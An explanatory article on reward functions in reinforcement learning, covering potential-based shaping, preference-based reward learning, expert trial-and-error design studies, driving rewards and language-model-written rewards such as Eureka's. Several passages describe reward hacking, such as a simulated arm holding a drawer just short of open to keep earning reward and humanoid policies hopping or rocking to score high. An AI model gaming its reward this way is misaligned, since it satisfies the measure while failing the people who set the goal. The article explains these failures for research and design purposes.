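# Hand-written and learned reward functions in reinforcement learning: the cost of changing the goal and how far learned rewards generalise

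## What a reward function does and where it can come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent takes, a rule called the reward function turns what happened into a number. Training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total of these numbers. Researchers have applied the method to video games, robots and language models.

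The designer states the goal in the reward function, and usually nowhere else, so a different goal usually needs a different reward function. For a long time, designers wrote reward functions by hand, as code or formulas. The alternative is a learned reward, which a program fits to data such as recordings of the task, pictures of the finished result, or people's judgments of which attempt was better. Learned rewards could make a new goal much easier to state, depending on how well they generalise beyond the data they were fitted to.

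### The formal picture

Take a robot arm in front of a cabinet with three drawers. Its owner wants the middle drawer open, and later the upper one. The usual mathematical model for such a problem is the Markov decision process, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define by six ingredients:

- a set of states (where the arm's joints are, how far each drawer is out)
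- a set of actions (motor commands)
- the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after an action
- a distribution over starting states
- the reward function R(s, a, s'), a number for going from state s to state s' by action a
- a discount rate γ between 0 and 1

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its return on one attempt is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now counts for 0.729. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

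Without the reward, that list describes an arm and a cabinet but not the goal. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a task as a particular reward function on a given decision process. By this definition, the middle drawer and the upper drawer are two tasks in the same environment.

Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step, the reward, captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for this to be true, rather than confirming or refuting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude some goals, including those with incommensurable parts, where no amount of one thing makes up for another. Suppose the arm's owner sets a reward of 1 for an open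 drawer and −1,000 for an injured hand. Those numbers imply that a one-in-two-thousand chance of injury is worth taking to open one drawer. A larger penalty would only lower the chance of injury that is worth taking, so it cannot express the goal of an owner who would refuse such a trade at any odds.

### Sparse and dense rewards

Let x be how far the middle drawer stands out from the cabinet, in metres, and d the distance from the gripper to the middle handle. A sparse reward pays only on success:

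R = 1 if x ≥ 0.20, otherwise 0

This rule is easy to write and hard to learn from. An untrained arm moves more or less at random, and random motion almost never grips a handle and pulls it out by 20 centimetres. Until that happens every attempt scores zero, and the learner cannot tell a near miss from a wave at the ceiling. A dense reward also pays for progress along the way:

R = 5x − d

Now every centimetre towards the handle raises the score. But the designer also has to supply the handle's position at every step, a reading of how far the drawer is out, and the number 5, which is a guess until a training run shows its effect.

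Dense rewards can also go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose the attempt ends as soon as the drawer reaches 20 centimetres. An arm that holds the drawer just short of that mark collects almost 1 at every step, which adds up to nearly 100 with γ = 0.99. Opening the drawer all the way would end the attempt and stop the reward, so the optimal policy never does this. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a policy earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

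For the upper drawer, both rules need a new x, the dense one needs a new d, and the weight of 5 may no longer suit the longer reach. *Cross-Domain Perceptual Reward Functions* (Edwards, Sood and Isbell, 2017) argues that someone might be willing to write a reward for all the cuts, holes and bindings that go into a table, but that doing the same for every type of furniture could be intractable. It proposes a goal-conditioned reward, R(s, g), which takes the goal g as an input, so the function stays fixed when the goal changes. A programmer can write such a function for three known drawers in a few lines, but it is much less obvious how to write one that also covers a cupboard door or a drawer that sticks.

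### Shaping a reward without changing the goal

Extra reward for progress is known as shaping, and it can change which policy is best. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer agent with a bonus for making contact with the ball, which might learn to touch the ball over and over instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping in 1999 that avoids this. The designer picks a potential function Φ, a number for each state that says roughly how promising it is, and replaces the original reward r with

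r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back costs one.

Shrink the drawer problem to three states: the gripper is Away from the handle, it is Gripping the handle, or the drawer is Open and the attempt ends. The original reward is 1 for going from Gripping to Open and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 0.2 for Away, 0.6 for Gripping and 0 for Open. Then:

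- Away to Gripping earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.34
- Gripping to Open earns 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.40
- Gripping back to Away earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.42
- staying Away earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02

For comparison, a careless designer might add 0.34 for every grip and subtract nothing for letting go. The returns from a start in Away are as follows.

| Behaviour | Original reward | Careless grip bonus | Potential-based shaping |
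|---|---|---|---|
| Grip, pull open | 0.90 | 1.24 | 0.70 |
| Grip, let go, grip again, pull open | 0.73 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Grip and let go forever | 0 | 1.79 | −0.20 |
| Never touch the handle | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

The careless bonus makes endlessly gripping and letting go the best behaviour. Potential-based shaping subtracts the starting state's potential, 0.20, from every return, so the ranking of behaviours cannot change.

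This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Over a whole attempt the shaping terms add up to γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …, where each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. These cancel, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot affect. Skalse and colleagues set out this argument and note that the potential must be zero in states that end the attempt. Otherwise a leftover term depends on where the agent finishes.

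The guarantee covers only the step from r to r'. If r rewards the wrong thing, shaping preserves the mistake. The theorem also does not supply a good Φ, so someone who knows the task has to design one. A Φ designed around the middle handle does not help the agent find the upper one.

### Where a reward can come from

Writing down a reward can be hard even for people who are good at the task. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the curb and a mild preference for the middle lane. They write that they can both drive competently but would not be confident assigning weights to these factors. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

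There are now at least six places to get a reward from. For the drawer they look like this:

- A person writes code such as 5x − d.
- A language model writes that code from a description of the task and the available variables.
- Someone supplies a picture of the open drawer, and the reward measures how closely the camera's view resembles it. This is a perceptual reward: it comes from what a sensor shows, with no direct reading of x or d.
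- Someone demonstrates the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstration. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell treated in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).
- People watch pairs of attempts and pick the better one, and a model learns to score attempts in line with their choices.
- A general model, which somebody has already trained on large amounts of video and text, judges the arm's video against the words "open the middle drawer".

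An early example of the last kind is MineCLIP, built for the video game Minecraft. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the model was trained on a large collection of videos with accompanying text, and it scores the last several frames of play against a written goal. It uses several frames because a goal like "shear the sheep to obtain wool" is hard to verify from just one. The user can change the goal by typing a new sentence, which is about as little work as such a change could take, provided that the score is meaningful for that sentence.

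### Turning comparisons into numbers

Comparisons need a bit of mathematics, because a person who says "the left one" has not given a number. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. To get from choices to rewards they used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write R(A) for the total reward over clip A. Then

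P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If clip A has a return of 2 and clip B a return of 1, the model predicts that people choose A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. A gap of two points gives 88%, and equal returns give 50%. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward means adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

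The prediction depends only on the difference between the two returns, so returns of 102 and 101 also give 73%. People's choices therefore don't determine where zero lies, and Christiano and colleagues adjusted their learned rewards to average zero. They also allowed for carelessness by assuming that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the 73% to 71% and caps the prediction at 95%, however large the difference.

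In this model, the rate at which raters disagree indicates how far apart the returns of two clips are. If raters always chose the clip with the higher return, their answers would only rank the clips, and a gap of 1 would look the same as a gap of 100. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons can be insufficient to find the best policy when outcomes involve chance. For example, knowing that a fully open drawer is better than a half-open one, which is better than a closed one, does not settle whether a certain half-open drawer is better than an even chance of the other two. Their result assumes unlimited data and errors that follow the formula exactly, and neither assumption holds for real raters.

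### Four meanings of "the reward generalises"

Papers on learned rewards often report that a reward generalises. The term has at least four meanings, and a reward can generalise in one sense but not the others.

The goal can change while the cabinet and the arm stay the same, so that the reward now has to score attempts on the upper drawer. A fixed rule about the middle drawer cannot score these attempts. A goal-conditioned reward might, if what it learned about one goal carries over to goals outside its training data.

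A learned reward may have to work in a new environment where the goal is the same but the dynamics differ, such as a cabinet with stiffer runners, or a real cabinet after training in simulation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that when a reward is inferred from behaviour, there is no guarantee that a small change in dynamics will do little harm.

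A new robot body or camera may change a perceptual reward even when the task stays the same, because a different gripper fills part of the picture and a camera on the other side of the room changes all of it. The formula 5x − d gives the same number whichever gripper does the pulling.

The learner can also change. This is the easiest change to forget, because the goal, cabinet and arm stay the same while a new policy trains from scratch on the finished reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) points out that most earlier work judged a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it. That policy may behave well even if the reward is useless for training another one, because the reward model was trained mostly on situations the first policy got into, and an untrained policy gets into others. McKinney and colleagues address this with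 a retraining test, in which they freeze the reward, train a new policy on it, and measure that policy's true success at the task.

Hand-written rewards do not automatically pass all of these tests either. The 5x − d rule scores every learner the same way. A clumsy learner may never discover that holding the drawer just short of open earns more reward, but a better one probably will.

### The old promise of transfer

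Much of the hope for learned rewards goes back to Ng and Russell's claim, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, that the reward, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the ...". Abbeel and Ng repeated the claim in 2004 and called it the presupposition on which the entire field rests.

A reward function can be much simpler than the policy that carries it out. The reward 5x − d fits on one line, while its policy may be a large neural network. A policy that copies an expert's movements can also fail when conditions change. Abbeel and Ng note that blindly following an expert driver's path would not work on a highway, because the traffic is different each time. A preference for keeping one's distance from other cars still makes sense in traffic the expert never met.

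But in the highway case the traffic changes while the goal stays the same. When the goal itself changes, the reward has to be replaced, though what the arm has learned about its joints and about pulling handles is still worth keeping. The claim is also about the true reward function, the one that describes the task, and a learned reward is an estimate of it. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge this. They guarantee a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, but they do not guarantee that their algorithm recovers that function.

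## What it costs to rewrite a reward for each new goal

Suppose the owner of the robot arm now wants it to put a mug in the middle drawer and close the drawer. The old reward, 5x − d, pays for an open drawer, so somebody has to write a new one. The work goes roughly like this:

1. Choose the variables that define success, such as the mug's position, how far the drawer is out, and whether the gripper has let go. If a cracked mug counts as a failure, the force on the mug matters too.
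2. Find a way to measure them. A simulator stores all of these numbers. In a real kitchen a camera has to locate the mug, and once the drawer closes the camera can't see it.
3. Write dense terms, so that the arm earns something before its first success: for approaching the mug, lifting it, lowering it into the drawer and closing the drawer. The bonus for closing must wait until the mug is inside. Otherwise an arm that never moves collects it from the start.
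4. Weight the terms against each other.
5. Train a policy.
6. Watch what it does. It might throw the mug.
7. Revise the terms or the weights, and train again.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods for automating this loop and mentions that it is jokingly called "graduate student descent". The loop has four costs, and a learned reward would not affect them all in the same way.

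| Cost | In the mug task | Could a learned reward remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Deciding what counts as success and progress | Partly: people supply pictures, demonstrations or judgments instead of a rule |
| Measuring | Locating the mug, reading the drawer, sensing force | Yes, if the camera shows everything that matters |
| Tuning | Choosing weights over several rounds | Partly: the weights go, but choices about data and model training replace them |
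| Retraining | Training a policy on each version of the reward | No: a policy still has to learn from the finished reward |

Specifying rewards takes more work as the number of goals grows. In the furniture example from Edwards and colleagues, a bench needs cuts and holes just as a table does, but in different places. The code that detects a cut might be reusable, but most of the rest would have to be rewritten.

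A reward can be hard to measure even when its rule is simple. In one experiment by Edwards and colleagues, an agent has to reach a room of a given colour in a randomly generated maze. The hand-written reward is 1 in the right room and 0 elsewhere, but computing it requires the room's coordinates. They let each attempt run for 1,000 steps because ending it on arrival would also have required the room's location.

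A camera helps only with what is visible. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that two of the researchers rated, from videos of trained policies, whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on simple tabletop tasks, but at only 0.36 on simulated care tasks, such as scratching a patient's itch. One scratching policy scored well on the benchmark's hand-written reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain, and the force was available from the simulator. The study had only two raters, but a reward computed from video alone probably wouldn't reliably detect such excessive force.

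### How experts write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then observed 30 people, who each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and to train the best agent they could. "Expert" here means someone who had done research in reinforcement learning or taken an in-depth course in it, and more than half were PhD students.

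The task was a small game called Hungry Thirsty, played on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls. The grid was 6 × 6 for the first 12 participants, who struggled with it, and 4 × 4 for the rest. An attempt lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. The agent becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is to be fed for as many steps as possible.

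A reward function in this game is just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Here are three versions:

| State | True goal | Equal pay | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The "equal pay" reward gives as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for being fed. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking receives 1 per step, the highest reward in any state. Walking to the food can only lower its total reward, because the agent will eventually become thirsty and then receive −1 for every step back to the water. The optimal policy is therefore to keep drinking and never eat.

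The participant's reward makes the obvious fix, which is to give a higher reward for being fed, but it still fails in some layouts. An agent that drinks forever earns 0.5 per step. Relative to that, each step spent fed and not thirsty gains 0.5, and each step spent hungry and thirsty loses 0.55. An agent that reaches the food can expect about nine fed steps before it gets thirsty, a gain of 4.5. If the water is three steps away, the walk back loses 1.65, so the trip comes out ahead. At nine steps, the longest distance on the small grid, the walk back loses 4.95, which is more than the meal gained. On 61% of nine-step trips, the agent also gets thirsty before it reaches the food. This rough count ignores discounting and the end of the attempt, but it agrees with Booth and colleagues, who computed the optimal policies and found that this reward works when food and water are in adjacent corners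 and fails when they are in opposite ones. The same participant said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 worked in the adjacent layouts and only 14 in the opposite ones. So 53% of the experts wrote a reward that did not encode the task, although they had only four numbers to choose. Booth and colleagues attribute most of these errors to participants rating how good each state was in itself and using those ratings as rewards, whereas training maximises the sum of rewards over time. About 83% of participants did this, and only about 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate. Nearly all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse true goal.

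Participants also fitted their rewards to the learning algorithm they were using. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all of these with three standard algorithms, and counted a submitted reward as overfitted if a reward the same participant had discarded clearly beat it with at least one algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One of them discarded a reward that yielded 138,092 fed steps over a training run with an algorithm called DDQN for one that yielded 1,031.

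That criterion is fairly loose, since a reward only has to lose one comparison, possibly on an algorithm its designer never meant to use. The computational experiments in the same paper are stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained simple agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a rank correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For 107 rewards that participants had written, rankings under different deep learning algorithms had correlations of 0.25 or less. A hand-written reward can therefore need new tuning when only the learner changes.

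### How much of the cost is tuning

In the Hungry Thirsty study, choosing weights and retraining were mixed together, and training one deep learning agent took between 3 and 11 minutes even on this tiny grid. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. The researchers asked 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to tune a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The participants were given the reward's eight terms and only had to set the weights, without training any agents. They saw 15 pairs of video clips in which a domain expert had marked the better landing, and after each adjustment they could check whether their reward gave the better clip the higher return.

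Five participants worked only with the returns. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward agreed with the expert's choices. The score is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the total, ignoring ties, so 12 right out of 15 gives 0.6. Participants without the score adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, and those with it 44 times. Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on the final rewards. Agents trained on rewards from the group without the score landed on the pad in 20% of attempts, compared with 63% for the group with it.

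The standard error for the unaided group was also 20 percentage points. With five participants, an error that large would result if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The success rates are therefore uncertain, but the effort is clear. Trained people made dozens of adjustments, even with the specifying and measuring already done for them.

Some rewards are less sensitive to their weights. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) studies simulated people with muscles who press the right button in response to a signal. When the reward contained no penalty for effort, any completion bonus between 0.5 and 100 led to 100% accuracy, though larger bonuses slowed training. The weight on distance could also vary by a factor of a thousand with hardly any effect. Results were more sensitive to the effort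 penalty. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025), which used the same kind of simulation, found that too large a penalty stops the simulated person from moving at all. Tuning seems to take little work when all the terms favour the same behaviour, but much more when they conflict.

### A harder case: driving

A reward function for driving has to balance many competing objectives. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. A designer has to find all such attributes, decide how to measure each one and combine the measurements into one number. The right combination may also differ by region and by who is in the car, so the designer could need many reward functions for good driving instead of one.

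Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving. In 13 of them, the reward included shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but none of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail had that guarantee. All eight research groups that described how they arrived at their rewards had used trial and error.

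For nine of the rewards, Knox and colleagues could work out the return of an imagined trip. Seven gave a higher return to a car that drives halfway and crashes than to one that stays parked. For a finer test they asked how likely a successful trip must be before driving earns as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose a successful trip has a return of 10, a crash −90 and staying parked 0. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return when the probability of a successful trip, p, is 0.9, so the reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than nine trips for every crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 95 kilometres, even though a penalty of −90 looks severe.

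By this measure, none of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would still have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where this standard hardly applies.)

A smaller crash penalty may help early in training. Under a realistic penalty, a car that cannot drive yet may correctly learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true penalty in the definition of the task, but starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the driving improves. This seems right, but the designer then also has to tune the schedule for raising the penalty.

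### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers often get rewards wrong, so perhaps the robot shouldn't take them literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's example, a designer who has seen only grass and dirt writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the designer never thought of.

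Their method assumes that the designer wrote something that works well in the environments they had in mind. Write v for the weights on the page, w for the weights the designer might have meant, and φ for how much of each terrain a robot following v crosses in the training environment. Then

P(v given w) ∝ exp(β w·φ)

The product w·φ is the value of the robot's training behaviour if the designer meant w. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each w, given the v that the designer wrote.

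Suppose two candidates for w differ only in how they treat lava. The first gives it no penalty, and the second subtracts 20 points for it. The training environment has no lava, so both candidates give w·φ the same value there, and the written reward gives no evidence for one over the other. If they were equally likely beforehand, they still are. Suppose that in the new environment a short route through one cell of lava scores 6 points under the first candidate and −14 under the second, while a detour scores 3 under both. The robot picks the route with the highest worst-case score, which is the detour.

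In simulated grid worlds, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots planning this way avoided lava far better than robots that took the reward literally, including when the robots had no "lava" variable and saw only raw sensor readings. The gain was smaller when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every cell into a known terrain type, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The robot would also avoid unexpected things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The method requires rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and estimating the probabilities involves solving many planning problems.

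Many of the experts' rewards in Booth and colleagues' study worked in some layouts and failed in others, which is the situation inverse reward design is meant for. But five of the 30 failed even in the easy layouts, and a robot that assumed competence would draw the wrong conclusion from those. The method also addresses new surroundings rather than new goals, so the robot would not learn from it that the owner now wants the mug put away.

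Designers normally look for one reward that works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. To save effort, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let designers write a separate reward for each environment. They treat each reward as evidence about a common reward and combine the evidence by multiplying the probabilities. For example, a reward written for a room with a vase and no people gives evidence about the weight on vases, and one written for a room with a person and no vase gives evidence about the weight on people.

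Two studies compared designing a separate reward for each environment with designing one reward for all of them. Participants set the reward weights with sliders, 30 of them for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Across the two studies, designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average, and its ease-of-use ratings were 84.6% higher. It also led to 69.8% less regret in environments the participants had not seen. Regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour.

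In a wider set of grid worlds, the reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. The method did best when each environment contained some but not all of the relevant features. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the time saving was no longer statistically significant. Participants also saw the path they were supposed to produce, so they did not have to decide what good behaviour was. The method reduces tuning, but the designer still has to name the features and measure them.

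### What hand-written rewards do well

Hand-written rewards are better than these flaws suggest, because they can be checked by reading them. Knox and colleagues found the flaws by reading formulas and adding up the returns of imagined trips, without training any cars. They did have to write to the researchers behind nine of the ten papers they studied most closely, because the publications left out parts of the problem. A neural network that scores video has no formula to read, so a comparable check requires finding or making suitable clips, which may not be representative.

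People without training can read simple rewards too. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) gave 15 non-experts a table of rewards for a small robot task and asked which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. They were right 91% of the time, about as often as with a plain list of goals. Another 15 wrote the specifications themselves. They got rewards right at least as often as goals, but writing rewards took 149 seconds, compared with 82 for goals, and they found it more demanding. The tasks had six or seven true-or-false facts and no randomness, so the results may not carry over to tasks like driving. A readable reward can also still be misread, as the Hungry Thirsty experts showed.

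A hand-written reward is also exact where the state is known. If a sensor on the drawer gives x, a reward of 5x needs no training data and does not depend on the camera angle. But the reward is exact only about what the designer wrote, which may differ from what the designer wanted. In HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots, the hand-written reward for walking and crawling is high for some behaviour that is neither. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes two scripted policies that earned a high reward by hopping while facing backwards and by rocking in place.

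Some changes of goal take almost no work. Changing the reward 5x − d to target the upper drawer instead of the middle one takes a few small edits, because the two goals have the same form.

### One reward for many goals

When many goals share a form, the designer can write one goal-conditioned reward, R(s, g), that takes the goal g as an input. A common version is sparse. *Safety Guaranteed Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning Planner and Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes each goal as a true-or-false test on the state, with a reward of −1 at every step until the state passes. For the drawer, g could be the desired opening in centimetres, and the test could be whether the drawer is within 1 centimetre of it. The same line of code then covers every opening from 0 to 40 centimetres.

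The policy usually takes g as an input as well. After training on a range of openings, the arm can try for an opening of 12 or 25 centimetres without another training run. If new goals resemble those used in training, a goal-conditioned policy can therefore remove the need to retrain, which a learned reward cannot do by itself. For other goals, the reward is still correct but the policy may fail.

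This reward is still sparse, so an arm that never reaches the requested opening learns nothing useful. Andrychowicz and colleagues addressed this in 2017 with hindsight experience replay. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) summarises the method as treating a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at the goal the agent actually reached. If the arm aims for 20 centimetres and gets to 7, the attempt counts as a success for the goal of 7 centimetres.

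| Step | Opening after the step | Reward if the goal is 20 cm | Reward if the goal is 7 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 7 cm | −1 | 0 |

The program stores the attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with 7 centimetres in its place. The second copy is valid because the same motor commands would have moved the drawer in the same way whatever the goal was. The reward rule is known, so recalculating the reward takes almost no computation. The policy learns from the second copy how to open a drawer by 7 centimetres, which makes it more likely to reach 10 centimetres on a later attempt, and then 20. *GCHR* (2025) explains that the replacement goal can be any state the agent reached later in the same attempt, not only the final one. The method requires a learning algorithm that can use experience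 from attempts at other goals.

Relabelling works only if the agent makes some progress towards the goals that matter. If the arm never touches the drawer, the drawer stays shut, and relabelling produces only examples of reaching an opening of 0 centimetres. The designer may then need demonstrations, a dense reward or an easier starting position to get the arm to the handle.

The program must also determine which goal an attempt reached. *MHER* (2021) writes this as a function φ from states to goals and notes that the usual method assumes φ is available. For the drawer, φ is a sensor reading, but for "the mug is in the drawer, unbroken", someone still has to work out how to measure whether the goal was reached, and relabelling does not help with that.

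Goals of this kind specify where an attempt should end up, but not how it should get there. Rani and colleagues point out that a route with an avoidable detour is never the shortest way to any goal, so no goal can specify the detour. An owner who wants the arm to go the long way around a sleeping cat has to add a term to the reward and tune its weight.

The goals must also share a form for a programmer to pass them in as g. Different opening distances for one drawer share a form, as do different positions of one mug on a table. A drawer, a cupboard door and a flat-packed bench have no obvious common variable, so for each of them someone has to choose the variables, find a way to measure them, and write a new test.

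## Reward code written by language models

Reward functions are usually short programs, which language models write well, so a language model can turn "open the middle drawer" into code such as 5x − d. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) also automates the tuning. Its system writes several reward functions, trains an agent on each, and returns the results to the language model, which revises the code.

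### How the loop works

One round goes like this:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that lists the available variables.
2. It writes a batch of candidate rewards, each made of named components.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each candidate.
4. A judge picks the best agent. This can be a success test, a person or another model.
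5. The language model receives the winning code and a record of the training run, and writes the next batch.

For the drawer, a candidate from the first batch might look like this, with `x` and `d` as before:

```
reach = exp(-10 * d)      # 1 at the handle, 0.37 at 10 cm
pull  = x / 0.20          # 1 when the drawer is open
reward = reach + pull
```

Suppose the training record then shows these averages:

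| | Start of training | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reach` | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| `pull` | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Success rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The arm has learned to hover at the handle, and the drawer has never moved. Eureka's prompt includes advice for this case: if a component hardly changes during training, the model should consider rescaling it, rewriting it or dropping it. The model can also add a component:

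```
reach = exp(-10 * d)
grip  = 1 if both fingers touch the handle, else 0   # new
pull  = x / 0.20
reward = reach + grip + 5 * pull                     # new weight
```

The arm is now rewarded for closing its fingers, the step it was missing. But if the attempt ends when the drawer reaches 20 centimetres, this reward has the same flaw as 5x − d, because the arm can collect about 7 per step by holding the drawer just short of open. A `pull` value close to 1 with a success rate of zero in the next training record would be a strong hint of this flaw. Without the success rate, the record would appear to show steady progress.

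### What Eureka showed

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka, their system for writing rewards with GPT-4, on 29 simulated tasks with 10 different robot bodies, including four-legged robots, a drone and pairs of human-like hands. They compared its rewards with the benchmarks' own dense rewards, which experienced researchers had written. They report that Eureka outperformed the expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because they also report that Eureka matched or beat the expert rewards on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 out of 29.

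The normalised score compares both rewards with training directly on the task's own success measure:

score = (Eureka − success measure) / |expert − success measure|

If agents trained on the success measure reach 2 points, those trained on the expert reward reach 6, and those trained on Eureka's reward reach 8, the score is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5, an improvement of 50%. A few tasks had extreme values, so Ma and colleagues limited each score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. One task at the upper limit still adds almost seven percentage points to the average, so the average of 52% may not describe a typical task.

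The success measure also guided the search. In one task, which is close to the drawer example, a robot arm has to open a cabinet, and the measure is 1 if the cabinet's position variable exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise. Somebody had already written that rule when Eureka searched for a dense reward to help an agent satisfy it, but the mug task has no such rule yet.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidate rewards, so they trained up to 400 agents to find one reward. A search took less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors. The experts in Booth and colleagues' study tried about four rewards each. Eureka could also score every candidate on the measure later used to compare its rewards with expert-written ones. But the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the expert-written rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

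Revising the rewards helped more than extra attempts alone. Two rounds of 16 candidates produced better rewards than 32 candidates written at once. The average normalised score on the nine-task benchmark fell by 28.6% when the model received only the success measure and not the values of the individual components. On the tasks tested, starting Eureka from an expert's reward gave better results than either the expert's reward or Eureka alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them into a reward. This fits the Hungry Thirsty study, in which about half of the experts got the four numbers wrong even though they were given the variables.

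### Racing without a success measure

Many goals have no ready-made measure of success. Text2Reward, another early system, uses human feedback instead. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, it generates dense reward code from an instruction, and in its interactive version a person watches the trained agent and types comments for the next revision. This works when there is one agent to watch per round, but few people would want to do it for 400.

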